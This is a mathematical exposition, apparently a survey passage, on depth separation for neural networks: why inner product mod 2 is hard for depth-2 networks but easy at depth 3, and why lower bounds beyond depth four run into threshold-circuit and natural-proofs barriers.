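The proof replaces the first layer's activations with sums of waves and the second layer's with polynomials. The product of two waves is another wave, since $e^{ia}e^{ib} = e^{i(a+b)}$. A power of a sum of waves therefore expands into a longer sum of waves, and the two hidden layers can be replaced by one. The fifth power of a sum of 100 waves has at most about 92 million terms. The degree of the polynomial depends on $\epsilon$ but not on $d$, which keeps the number of terms polynomial. For targets with more hidden layers, the same method gives a width polynomial in $p$ for fixed $\epsilon$, but the exponent grows rapidly with the number of layers. Applied to radial functions, the method also improves the $\epsilon^{-9}$ of Safran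 and colleagues to $\epsilon^{-5}$.

The condition on the weights excludes the depth-3 networks for Daniely's sine, whose weights grow like $d^3$. It may also exclude a slowly varying function if every small deep network that approximates it has large weights that partly cancel. Venturi and colleagues asked whether their result extends to every function that has a constant Lipschitz constant and can be computed in polynomial time. If it did, no such function would be hard for depth-2 networks to approximate to constant accuracy on a domain of constant radius. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) proved that a function built from inner product mod 2 is hard in this setting for depth-2 networks whose weights are at most exponential.

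## Inner product mod 2 and two-layer networks

A depth-3 ReLU network with about $2d$ neurons computes inner product mod 2, $\mathrm{IP}_d$, exactly. A depth-2 network with moderate weights needs exponentially many neurons even to approximate it roughly on average. The hard functions of the previous section oscillate rapidly, but $\mathrm{IP}_d$ extends to the cube with Lipschitz constant 4, so rapid oscillation can't explain why it is hard for depth-2 networks.

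### A small network of depth 3

For bits, $z_i = [x_i + y_i - 1]_+$ is 1 if $x_i$ and $y_i$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. One hidden layer of $d$ neurons computes all the $z_i$, and their sum $s$ is the number of shared 1s. The parity of a whole number $s$ between 0 and $d$ is

$$s - 2[s-1]_+ + 2[s-2]_+ - 2[s-3]_+ + \dots,$$

where the last term contains $[s-(d-1)]_+$. The graph of this expression zigzags between 0 and 1. The second hidden layer has the $d$ neurons $[s]_+, [s-1]_+, \dots, [s-(d-1)]_+$. Each of them adds up the $z_i$ in its own weighted sum, so $s$ doesn't need a neuron. With the output neuron, the size is $2d+1$.

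For $\mathbf{x} = (1,1,1)$ and $\mathbf{y} = (1,0,1)$, the first hidden layer outputs $(1,0,1)$, so $s = 2$. The second hidden layer outputs $2, 1, 0$, and the output neuron returns $2 - 2\cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 = 0$. This is correct because the vectors have two 1s in common, an even number.

Parity alone doesn't need the extra layer, because a depth-2 network can compute the parity of $d$ single bits with $d$ hidden neurons by applying the same zigzag to $x_1 + \dots + x_d$. Inner product mod 2 is the parity of $d$ products, and a depth-2 network has no layer to compute the products first.

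### No single gate is much better than chance

*Threshold circuits of bounded depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) used $\mathrm{IP}_d$ to separate depth 2 from depth 3 for threshold circuits with polynomial weights. The separation holds because a small depth-2 circuit for $\mathrm{IP}_d$ would need a bottom gate that predicts $\mathrm{IP}_d$ noticeably better than chance, and no threshold gate does. The version below also allows large weights in the bottom gates.

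Define the correlation of a gate $g$ with $\mathrm{IP}_d$ as the fraction of inputs where $g = 1$ and $\mathrm{IP}_d = 1$, minus the fraction where $g = 1$ and $\mathrm{IP}_d = 0$. Suppose a circuit with $s$ bottom gates computes $\mathrm{IP}_d$, and its top gate has whole-number weights of size at most $W$. The top gate's sum

$$T = a_1g_1 + \dots + a_sg_s + b$$

is at least 1 where $\mathrm{IP}_d = 1$ and at most 0 elsewhere. Multiply $T - \tfrac12$ by $+1$ where $\mathrm{IP}_d = 1$ and by $-1$ elsewhere. The result is at least $\tfrac12$ at every input, so its average is too. Each gate contributes $a_j$ times its correlation to this average. The constant contributes almost nothing, because $\mathrm{IP}_d$ is 1 on almost exactly half the inputs. Some gate must therefore have a correlation of at least about $1/(2sW)$ in absolute value.

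To bound the correlations from above, write $\mathrm{IP}_d$ as a table with a row for each $\mathbf{x}$ and a column for each $\mathbf{y}$, with $+1$ where the value is 1 and $-1$ where it is 0. For $d = 2$, with the vectors in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} - & - & - & - \\ - & + & - & + \\ - & - & + & + \\ - & + & + & - \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any two distinct rows agree in exactly half the columns. If their vectors differ in position $i$, then flipping $y_i$ changes the sign in exactly one of the two rows, so the rows agree in one column of each pair that differs only in $y_i$ and disagree in the other. The rows are therefore orthogonal vectors of squared length $2^d$.

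A rectangle is a set $A$ of rows together with a set $B$ of columns. Adding up the rows in $A$ gives a vector of squared length $|A|\,2^d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its entries in the columns of $B$ add up to at most

$$\sqrt{|A|\,|B|\,2^d}$$

in absolute value. The pluses and minuses in any rectangle therefore nearly cancel, compared with the $4^d$ entries of the whole table. If several rectangles share no rows and no columns, the same inequality bounds their combined sum by $2^{3d/2}$.

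A threshold gate outputs 1 when $\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{x}\rangle + \langle\mathbf{v},\mathbf{y}\rangle + c > 0$. Sort the rows by $\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{x}\rangle$ and the columns by $\langle\mathbf{v},\mathbf{y}\rangle$, and the gate's 1s form a staircase. Cut the rows in half. The columns where every row of the upper-valued half has a 1 form a rectangle with that half, and two smaller staircases remain, which share no rows or columns. Cutting these in the same way, $d$ times in all, leaves only single rows. Each round produces rectangles with separate rows and columns, so each contributes at most $2^{3d/2}$, and so do the single rows at the end. The gate's correlation is therefore at most

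$$\frac{(d+1)\,2^{3d/2}}{4^d} = (d+1)\,2^{-d/2}.$$

For $d = 100$ this is about $9 \times 10^{-14}$. Comparing it with $1/(2sW)$ shows that the circuit needs at least about $2^{d/2}/(2(d+1)W)$ gates, which is over 5 billion for $d = 100$ and $W = 1{,}000$.

The argument also covers neurons with increasing activation functions, because they are mixtures of threshold gates. For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum $z$ never exceeds $M$,

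$$[z]_+ = \int_0^M \mathbf{1}\{z > t\}\,dt,$$

so its correlation with $\mathrm{IP}_d$, now the average of its output times the sign in the table, is at most $M(d+1)2^{-d/2}$.

In 2013, Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, applied the hardness of inner product to a model of probability distributions. A restricted Boltzmann machine assigns to each vector $\mathbf{v}$ of bits a probability proportional to $e^{N(\mathbf{v})}$, where

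$$N(\mathbf{v}) = \langle\mathbf{b},\mathbf{v}\rangle + \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{\langle\mathbf{w}_j,\mathbf{v}\rangle + c_j}\right).$$

This $N$ is a depth-2 network with a smoothed ReLU and one neuron per hidden unit of the machine. If the machine made every pair with $\mathrm{IP}_d = 1$ twice as probable as every pair with $\mathrm{IP}_d = 0$, the values of $N$ on the two kinds of pair would differ by $\log 2$. Such a machine needs exponentially many hidden units unless its weights are exponentially large.

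### Large weights in one layer, or in both

The argument above fails if the top gate can have weights far above $2^{d/2}$, because tiny correlations may then add up. Jürgen Forster later found an argument that works for any top weights, as long as the bottom weights are small. It uses the sign rank of a table of signs, which is the smallest rank of a real matrix whose entries have the same signs as the corresponding entries of the table.

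A small circuit would give $\mathrm{IP}_d$ a small sign rank. If a bottom gate has integer weights of size at most $W$, then $\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{x}\rangle$ takes at most $dW+1$ values, so the gate's table has at most $dW+1$ different rows and rank at most $dW+1$. The top gate adds multiples of $s$ such tables and a constant, and the resulting matrix has rank at most $s(dW+1)+1$. After subtracting a small constant, this matrix has the same signs as the $\mathrm{IP}_d$ table. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (Bun and Juvekar, 2026) cites a general form of this bound and explains Forster's method for bounding sign rank from below.

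A matrix of rank $r$ with the right signs gives unit vectors $\mathbf{p}_\mathbf{x}$ for the rows and $\mathbf{q}_\mathbf{y}$ for the columns, in $r$ dimensions, such that $\langle\mathbf{p}_\mathbf{x},\mathbf{q}_\mathbf{y}\rangle$ has the sign of the corresponding entry. Forster proved that the column vectors can be chosen to spread evenly in all $r$ directions, so that the average of $\langle\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}_\mathbf{y}\rangle^2$ over the columns is $1/r$ for every unit vector $\mathbf{p}$. A number between $-1$ and $1$ is at least as large in absolute value as its square, so the average of $|\langle\mathbf{p}_\mathbf{x},\mathbf{q}_\mathbf{y}\rangle|$ over the whole table is at least $1/r$. But the rows of the $\mathrm{IP}_d$ table are orthogonal, so this average is at most $2^{-d/2}$. Therefore $r \ge 2^{d/2}$, and the circuit needs about $2^{d/2}/(dW)$ gates. For $d = 100$ and $W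 = 1{,}000$, that is about 11 billion gates, regardless of the top weights.

The rank count doesn't depend on the activation, so the bound holds for depth-2 networks of ReLU neurons, or of sigmoid neurons, which output $1/(1+e^{-z})$, if the hidden weights are small whole numbers. It holds even if the output weights are arbitrary and the output is only barely above $\tfrac12$ where $\mathrm{IP}_d = 1$. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that depth-2 sigmoid networks with small whole-number weights in both layers are as powerful, up to polynomial factors, as threshold circuits with an unrestricted top gate over small-weight gates. This result assumes no required gap between the network's outputs for 0 and 1.

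Bun and Juvekar extended Forster's method to a different kind of table. They found functions that have polynomial-size circuits with an unrestricted top gate over majority gates, but for which the AND of two independent copies needs $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ gates on inputs of order $n$ bits. (The notation $\Omega(\sqrt n)$ means at least some constant times $\sqrt n$.)

Nobody knows whether polynomially many gates are enough for $\mathrm{IP}_d$ when the weights in both layers are unrestricted. By the two bounds above, a circuit of polynomial size would need weights of roughly $d/2$ bits or more in each layer. Chattopadhyay and Mande showed in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* that, when the top gate is unrestricted, large bottom weights can save exponentially many gates for some functions, so replacing them with small weights isn't a general way to reduce the open case to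 Forster's.

No function in $\mathsf{P}$ or $\mathsf{EXP}$ is known to need superpolynomially many gates in this setting. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some function in $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ needs $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates. The previous bound was $n^{2-\varepsilon}$. For functions in $\mathsf{P}$, the paper cites a bound of $n^{1.5-\varepsilon}$.

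### One value from four random ones

To approximate $\mathrm{IP}_d$ in $L_2$, a network only has to be nearly right on average. But a method that gets most values of $\mathrm{IP}_d$ right can be turned into one that gets every value right. Add vectors position by position mod 2. For any $\mathbf{x}'$ and $\mathbf{y}'$, let $\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{x}+\mathbf{x}'$ and $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{y}+\mathbf{y}'$. Adding the same vector twice changes nothing mod 2, so $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{a}+\mathbf{x}'$ and $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{b}+\mathbf{y}'$. Multiplying out the inner product of these two sums gives

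$$\mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) + \mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{y}') + \mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{x}',\mathbf{b}) + \mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{x}',\mathbf{y}') \bmod 2.$$

In the earlier example, $\mathbf{x} = (1,1,1)$ and $\mathbf{y} = (1,0,1)$. If $\mathbf{x}' = (0,1,1)$ and $\mathbf{y}' = (1,1,0)$, then $\mathbf{a} = (1,0,0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (0,1,1)$. The four values on the right are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 0 mod 2, the same as the inner product of $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$.

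If $\mathbf{x}'$ and $\mathbf{y}'$ are uniformly random, each of the four pairs is uniformly random on its own, whatever $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are. A method that errs on 1% of inputs therefore gets all four values right with probability at least 96%. Repeating this with fresh random vectors and taking the majority answer gives the right value at any chosen input, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. So for any type of computation that can carry out these extra steps, if computing $\mathrm{IP}_d$ on all inputs is hard, computing it on 99% of inputs is also hard.

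A depth-2 network can't carry them out directly, because adding four outputs mod 2 takes another layer. Safran and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2024 paper, which proves an $L_2$ gap between depths 2 and 3 for real inputs.

### A slowly varying target in a ball of constant radius

To get from bits to real numbers, replace each 0 by a random number in $[0,\tfrac14]$ and each 1 by a random number in $[\tfrac34,1]$. A uniformly random pair of Boolean vectors then becomes a random point in one of $4^d$ small cubes, one at each corner of $[0,1]^{2d}$. Let $\mathbf{v}$ stand for all $2d$ coordinates. The function

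$$f(\mathbf{v}) = \mathrm{IP}_d(\mathrm{round}(\mathbf{v})) \cdot \min\left\{1,\; 4\min_i |v_i - \tfrac12|\right\}$$

equals $\mathrm{IP}_d$ of the rounded point on all the small cubes. It has Lipschitz constant 4 and a fast algorithm, so it is polynomial-time benign.

However, the cube's corners are up to $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Shrinking the cube into a ball of constant radius brings neighbouring corners within order $1/\sqrt d$ of each other, so the function's Lipschitz constant grows to order $\sqrt d$. Safran and colleagues wanted the radius, the Lipschitz constant and the accuracy all to be constant. Among earlier exponential lower bounds, when the radius and Lipschitz constant are scaled to constants, Daniely's holds only for accuracy of order $d^{-3}$, and Eldan and Shamir's only for order $d^{-5}$.

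They solved the problem by giving each Boolean pair a label, a point $\mathbf{z}_i$ in another $2d$ dimensions. A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many points that are far apart, and they place $4^d$ labels in a ball of radius 0.8 with every two at least 0.4 apart. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ now stands for the $i$-th Boolean vector of length $2d$, the input distribution is uniform on the small cubes

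$$\left(\mathbf{z}_i,\; \tfrac{1}{4\sqrt d}\,\mathbf{x}_i\right) + \left[0, \tfrac{1}{12\sqrt d}\right]^{4d}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 4^d.$$

For an input $(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ from these cubes, the target is

$$f_d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \mathrm{IP}_d\left(\mathrm{round}(3\sqrt d\,\mathbf{x}),\; \mathrm{round}(3\sqrt d\,\mathbf{y})\right).$$

The formula ignores the labels, which only keep the small cubes apart. All the cubes lie within about distance 1 of the origin. Different cubes are more than 0.2 apart, so the target has a Lipschitz constant below 5 on them.

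The rounding formula jumps between the cubes, but Kirszbraun's theorem extends it from the cubes to the whole ball while keeping the Lipschitz constant it has on the cubes. Evaluating this extension outside the cubes seems to require knowing which label belongs to which Boolean vector, and the proof chooses that matching at random. So the target is easy to compute on every input the distribution can produce, but perhaps not on the whole ball.

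A depth-3 ReLU network of width $2d$ computes the target exactly on the cubes. After multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ by $3\sqrt d$, which the first layer's weights can do, each coordinate lies in $[0,\tfrac14]$ or $[\tfrac34,1]$. The two neurons in

$$[4x_i + 4y_i - 5]_+ - [4x_i + 4y_i - 6]_+$$

then output the AND of the rounded coordinates, and the second hidden layer computes the parity as before. By contrast, Safran and colleagues prove that every depth-2 network with weights of size at most $C$ has a mean squared error above $\tfrac{1}{400}$ unless its width is at least $e^{\Omega(d)}/\mathrm{poly}(C)$. This is exponential as long as $C$ is at most $2^{cd}$ for a small enough constant $c$. The theorem covers ReLU, threshold, sigmoid and many other activations. It has to exclude some wildly oscillating ones, since a single neuron with a suitable activation can compute any Boolean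 function.

### From a good average to every input

The proof assumes that a small depth-2 network approximates the target and converts it, one step at a time, into a small threshold circuit for inner product. The error grows at each step but stays below $\tfrac12$:

| After this step | Where the network is accurate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with the target $f_{104d}$ | on average over the small cubes | mean square $1/400$ |
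| Fix the position within the cubes | on average over one point per cube | mean square $1/399$ |
| Remove the labels | on average over pairs of bit vectors of length $104d$ | mean square $1/398$ |
| Randomize the input | at every pair of length $d$, on average over the random choices | 0.41 |
| Average many copies | at every pair of length $d$ | 0.45 |
| Replace the activations by thresholds | at every pair of length $d$ | 0.49 |

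Fixing the position only changes the constants in the hidden layer. Removing the labels is harder, because a network could compute the answer from them. For instance, if all the labels for pairs with inner product 1 lay in one half of the ball, a single threshold neuron could compute the answer.

This is why the proof matches labels to Boolean vectors at random. If each Boolean vector instead came with an independent random label, the network could do no better than with one fixed label. Its constants can absorb a fixed label, so it would be a network for inner product alone. In the actual distribution the matching is fixed, and a network might use it. But networks whose width and weights are below suitable exponential bounds can't fit even $2^{2d/3}$ random matches, let alone all $4^d$, so the labels barely help for nearly every matching.

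The randomizing step uses the four-value identity without adding outputs mod 2. It joins the four pairs into one longer pair,

$$(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{x}',\, \mathbf{x}',\, \mathbf{x}+\mathbf{x}',\, \mathbf{x}') \quad\text{and}\quad (\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{y}',\, \mathbf{y}',\, \mathbf{y}',\, \mathbf{y}+\mathbf{y}'),$$

whose inner product mod 2 is the sum of the four values, and therefore equals $\mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$. One evaluation of a network for longer inputs is now enough.

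However, this longer pair is far from uniformly random. Its blocks repeat, and the random vectors $\mathbf{x}'$ and $\mathbf{y}'$ can produce at most $4^d$ of the $4^{4d}$ possible pairs. A network could be right on nearly all pairs and still be wrong on all of these. To fix this without changing the answer, Safran and colleagues append $100d$ random positions, chosen so that an even number of them hold two 1s, and then shuffle all $104d$ positions.

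Shuffling erases everything about the pair except how many positions hold each of the combinations $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The appended positions make these four counts vary enough to mask most of what remains of the original structure. If $p$ is the probability of each resulting pair, then $\sqrt{\sum p^2}$ is at most 8 times its value for the uniform distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

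$$\mathbb{E}\,|N - \mathrm{IP}_{104d}| \;\le\; 8\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{398}} \;<\; 0.41,$$

where the expectation is over the random choices for one fixed pair $(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$. The bound holds for every such pair.

The last step removes the randomness by averaging the outputs of many copies of the network, each with its own random choices. With enough copies, the chance that the average at a given pair differs from its expected value by more than 0.04 is below $4^{-d}$. There are $4^d$ pairs, so some set of choices keeps the average within 0.04 of its expected value at every pair. The number of copies needed is polynomial in the width, the weights and $d$.

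The averaged network still has depth 2. Adding a fixed $\mathbf{x}'$ mod 2 replaces some coordinates $x_i$ by $1-x_i$, the appended bits become constants, and shuffling reorders the weights. Adjusting the hidden layer's weights and biases accounts for all three changes, and the output neuron can take the average. Replacing each activation with step functions gives a depth-2 threshold network with error at most 0.49 at every pair, so thresholding its output at $\tfrac12$ computes $\mathrm{IP}_d$ exactly. Safran and colleagues then apply a version of Hajnal and colleagues' theorem, by which a depth-2 threshold network with weights of size at most $C$ and error at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$ everywhere has width at least of order $\delta\,2^{d/3}/C$.

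For inner product there is a shorter route, because the correlation bound already concerns averages. Multiply $N - \tfrac12$ by $+1$ where $\mathrm{IP}_d = 1$ and by $-1$ elsewhere. If $N$ has mean squared error $\epsilon$ on random pairs of bit vectors, the average of this product is at least $\tfrac12 - \sqrt\epsilon$. With $m$ ReLU neurons and weights of size at most $C$, the neurons' correlations bound the same average by

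$$m\,(2d+1)(d+1)\,C^2\,2^{-d/2},$$

apart from a negligible term for the output constant. This also applies to the target $f$ on the small cubes in $[0,1]^{2d}$, since for each fixed position within the cubes the network is again a depth-2 network acting on bits. For $d = 200$, $C = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{400}$, depth 2 takes about $7 \times 10^{18}$ neurons, while about 600 are enough at depth 3.

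The correlation argument also gives a nearly optimal error bound. The constant $\tfrac12$ has a mean squared error of $\tfrac14$, and small depth-2 networks can barely improve on it. The randomization argument only gives a bound of $\tfrac1{16}$, even with more appended positions. But it could turn a new worst-case bound for inner product into an average-case one, because it doesn't depend on how the worst-case bound is proved.

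Both routes need a limit on the size of the weights. Safran and colleagues consider this limit mild because stable gradient descent would take exponentially many steps to reach larger weights.

### Why uniformly random inputs are easy

Hsu and colleagues proved that, under the uniform distribution on a cube, depth-2 networks of polynomial width can approximate every function with a constant Lipschitz constant to constant accuracy. That includes $f$, which is hard for depth-2 networks on the small cubes at the corners. The two results don't conflict, because a uniformly random point almost never lies in one of those small cubes. All $2d$ of its coordinates would have to be outside the interval from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac34$, which has probability $4^{-d}$.

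For $d = 100$, a uniformly random point usually has at least one of its 200 coordinates very close to $\tfrac12$, which makes $f$ close to 0. The constant 0 therefore approximates $f$ with a root mean squared error of about 0.01 on uniform inputs, compared with 0.71 on the small cubes. Safran and colleagues also use a distribution that is far from uniform, with all its probability in tiny cubes around exponentially many separate points.

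## Why proofs stop at depth four

Inner product mod 2 is hard for networks of depth 2 but easy at depth 3. Nobody has yet proved that any benign function is hard to approximate in $L_2$ for polynomial-size networks of any fixed depth greater than 2. For depth 4 or more, such a proof would also solve a problem about threshold circuits that has been open for decades.

### The circuit plus two layers

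Vardi and colleagues proved this connection. Fix a depth $k \ge 4$, and suppose that polynomial-size networks of depth $k$ cannot approximate some benign function under a distribution with polynomially bounded marginal density. Then

$$\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_{k-2},$$

which means that some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $k-2$. If the function is polynomial-time benign, the same argument gives the stronger conclusion $\mathsf{P} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_{k-2}$.

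The proof uses the construction that turns a circuit into a network, but now the number of layers matters. Suppose that every problem in $\mathsf{EXP}$ had polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $k-2$. The algorithm for a benign function turns the binary digits of the inputs into the binary digits of the output, so such circuits could do its work. For $k = 4$ the circuit has two layers of gates, and the network has four layers:

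| Layer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | ramps, which give the binary digits of the inputs |
| Hidden layer 2 | the circuit's bottom gates, two neurons each |
| Hidden layer 3 | the circuit's output gates, two neurons each |
| Output neuron | the real number that the output bits represent |

The digits are weighted sums of ramps, and each gate is the difference of two neurons. The next layer absorbs these sums into its own weights, so they need no extra layers. Reading the input and writing the output therefore take one layer each. The resulting depth-$k$ network would approximate the benign function, which contradicts the assumption that no such network exists.

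The proof needs a polynomial Lipschitz constant at the first layer. Without one, a single layer may need exponentially many ramps. The deep digit extractor avoids this only by adding layers as the number of digits grows. So even if the sawtooth $f_d$ is hard at every fixed depth, that need not imply anything about threshold circuits.

For $k = 3$ the construction allows only one layer of gates. The theorem would then imply that single threshold gates can't solve every problem in $\mathsf{EXP}$, which is already clear because a single threshold gate can't compute the exclusive or of two bits.

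At $k = 4$ the conclusion is $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_2$. It would be very surprising if this were false, since two layers of weighted votes could then solve every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. But nobody has proved it, even with $\mathsf{NEXP}$ (problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time) in place of $\mathsf{EXP}$. *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits* (Chen, 2018) shows that the $\mathsf{NEXP}$ version would follow from a slightly faster algorithm for finding the two points that are furthest apart among $n$ points in a space whose dimension is a power of $\log n$. Comparing all pairs takes time about $n^2$, and it would be enough to improve on this by a factor that grows faster than every fixed power of $\log n$.

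Restricting the network's weights to polynomially many bits doesn't avoid the barrier, because the compiled networks already meet that restriction. Requiring the weights themselves to be polynomial in $d$ does make a difference at depth 4. A lower bound there would then imply only that some function needs large depth-2 threshold circuits with polynomial weights, which Hajnal and colleagues proved for inner product mod 2. Under this stricter limit, the first open problem is at network depth 5, which corresponds to circuits of depth 3.

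### The 2020 barrier

In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) found a barrier to separating two constant depths. Suppose that polynomial-size networks of depth $k' > k \ge 4$ can approximate a function and those of depth $k$ cannot. Then polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $3k'+1$ can compute some function that those of depth $k-2$ cannot. For example, separating network depths 4 and 5 would give a function in $\mathsf{TC}^0_{16}$ that is not in $\mathsf{TC}^0_2$.

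This theorem requires the target's values to be polynomially bounded, apart from rare exceptions with little effect on the average. The target doesn't need a small Lipschitz constant or a fast algorithm. The input distribution has to meet two conditions. First, all but a $1/\text{poly}(d)$ fraction of its mass must lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Even Eldan and Shamir's heavy-tailed distribution satisfies this condition. Second, for nearly all inputs, the density of each coordinate given the others must be at most polynomial.

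The proof starts from the deeper network, which may have enormous weights, and builds a threshold circuit that imitates it. The circuit needs inputs with few digits, so the proof rounds each coordinate to a grid. This looks dangerous, since a network with enormous weights can change a great deal between a point and its rounded version. However, such changes are rare. One extra layer clips the network's output to a range from $-B$ to $B$. As a function of one coordinate, with the others fixed, the clipped network consists of some number $P$ of straight pieces. A piece with slope at least $S$ can have length at most $2B/S$ before it leaves the range. If the coordinate's density is at most $M$, it lands on a steep piece with probability at most

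$$\frac{2BPM}{S}.$$

With $B = 1$, $P = 10{,}000$ and $M = 10$, slopes above a billion affect at most one input in 5,000. If the grid is fine enough, rounding is also unlikely to move the coordinate across a steep piece.

On the grid, fractions with polynomially many digits can replace the network's weights with almost no change in its output. Threshold circuits can then do the arithmetic in binary, multiplying two numbers in depth 3 and adding polynomially many numbers in depth 2. If a polynomial-size circuit of depth $k-2$ could compute the same function as the whole circuit, adding one layer to read the input and another to write the output would give a depth-$k$ network for the target. Vardi and Shamir also showed that enormous weights save at most a constant factor in depth. If a polynomial-size network of constant depth $k$ can approximate a function under these conditions, so can a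 polynomial-size network of depth $3k+3$ with polynomially bounded weights.

The argument works only if $P$ is polynomial, which holds only if the deeper network has constant depth. A network with $d$ layers can have $2^d$ pieces, as the sawtooth does. The 2020 barrier therefore doesn't cover functions that need growing depth, such as logarithmic depth. The 2021 theorem does cover such functions, because it assumes an algorithm for the target instead of a deeper network. It applies to any lower bound at depth 4, even if the function has small networks only at a depth that grows with $d$, or has none.

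The 2021 theorem requires the target to be benign, but its condition on the distribution is weaker than the 2020 theorem's. If $x_1$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, each coordinate on its own has density 1, which satisfies the 2021 condition. The 2020 condition fails because $x_2$ has only one possible value once $x_1$ is fixed. Safran's 2026 hierarchy, which has exponential gaps at every depth, doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem, so neither barrier applies to it.

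### The situation at each depth

The table gives the consequences of a superpolynomial lower bound for a benign function in $L_2$. For a polynomial-time benign function, $\mathsf{P}$ replaces $\mathsf{EXP}$ in the last column.

| Network depth | Best lower bound | What a superpolynomial bound would prove |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | exponential, for weights up to exponential size | nothing new about circuits |
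| 3 | none superpolynomial | no known consequence for real inputs |
| 4 | none superpolynomial | $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_2$ |
| 5 | none superpolynomial | $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_3$ |
| $k \ge 6$ | none superpolynomial | $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_{k-2}$, despite the natural-proofs barrier |
| every fixed depth at once | none superpolynomial | $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$ |

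Depth 3 is the only case where current methods might yield a proof, but such a proof would need a new kind of target. The functions that are hard at depth 2 all apply a function of one variable to a sum of simple terms, and depth 3 is enough for that. Vardi and Shamir proved that if the function and the distribution are both radial, and networks of some constant depth and polynomial width approximate the function, then networks of depth 3 and polynomial width do too. If the coordinates are independent, a sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$ that constant-depth networks of polynomial width can approximate needs only depth 2.

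A depth-3 proof that doesn't settle the old problem also has to exploit the difficulty of real inputs. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, the network doesn't need the layer that reads digits, and a depth-3 network can compute anything that a depth-2 threshold circuit can. Proving that a function in $\mathsf{EXP}$ is hard for depth-3 networks on 0/1 inputs would therefore show that $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0_2$. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) gives a related barrier for growing depth. Proving that a 0/1-valued function of bits needs more than constant depth would place that function outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

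### Natural proofs

At depth 6 and above there is also evidence that the usual methods of proof can't work. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed in the 1990s that the known lower bounds for circuits followed a common pattern. To show that a function is hard, the proof identifies a property of its truth table. Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, list the three features that make such a proof "natural":

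- Usefulness: the hard function has the property, and no function with small circuits has it.
- Largeness: a noticeable fraction of all functions have the property.
- Constructiveness: an algorithm can check the property efficiently, given the whole truth table.

The correlation bound for inner product mod 2 fits this pattern. The values of a function of two $d$-bit vectors, written as signs, form a matrix. The spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For inner product the rows are orthogonal, so the norm is $2^{d/2}$. The staircase argument used only this norm, so it also works for any sign matrix whose norm is at most $3 \cdot 2^{d/2}$. Having a norm this small is a useful property, because any function with it needs exponentially many gates in a depth-2 circuit with small weights. The property is large, because a random sign matrix has norm close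 to $2 \cdot 2^{d/2}$. It is constructive, because an algorithm can compute the norm in time polynomial in the number of entries.

A natural proof therefore gives an efficient test that separates easy functions from random ones. No such test can exist for a family of pseudorandom functions, in which each secret key selects one function. Anyone with the key can evaluate its function quickly, but no efficient test can distinguish the function for a random key from a truly random function. The family can be a tiny share of all functions. For 20 input bits there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ Boolean functions, and a 1,000-bit key selects from at most $2^{1{,}000}$ of them.

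If small circuits of some type can compute a pseudorandom family, no natural proof can show that a function is hard for circuits of that type. The property used in such a proof would reject every member of the family, since they all have small circuits, but accept a noticeable fraction of random functions. Checking the property would then distinguish the family from random functions, so the family wouldn't be pseudorandom. This argument requires the family to withstand tests that read a function's whole truth table and run in time polynomial in the table's length.

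Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, and later Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks, found a candidate family of pseudorandom functions in $\mathsf{TC}^0_4$. If it is secure, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more. A lower bound for networks of depth $k$ implies one for circuits of depth $k-2$, so the barrier also applies to networks of depth 6 or more.

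The barrier depends on unproved cryptographic assumptions. Loff and colleagues proved a barrier without such assumptions for a weaker model, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. They considered proofs whose test is a small circuit of this kind, as it is in most known proofs. For circuits of depth $\ell \ge 7$, no such proof can give a bound above $2^{n^{7/(\ell-5)}}$.

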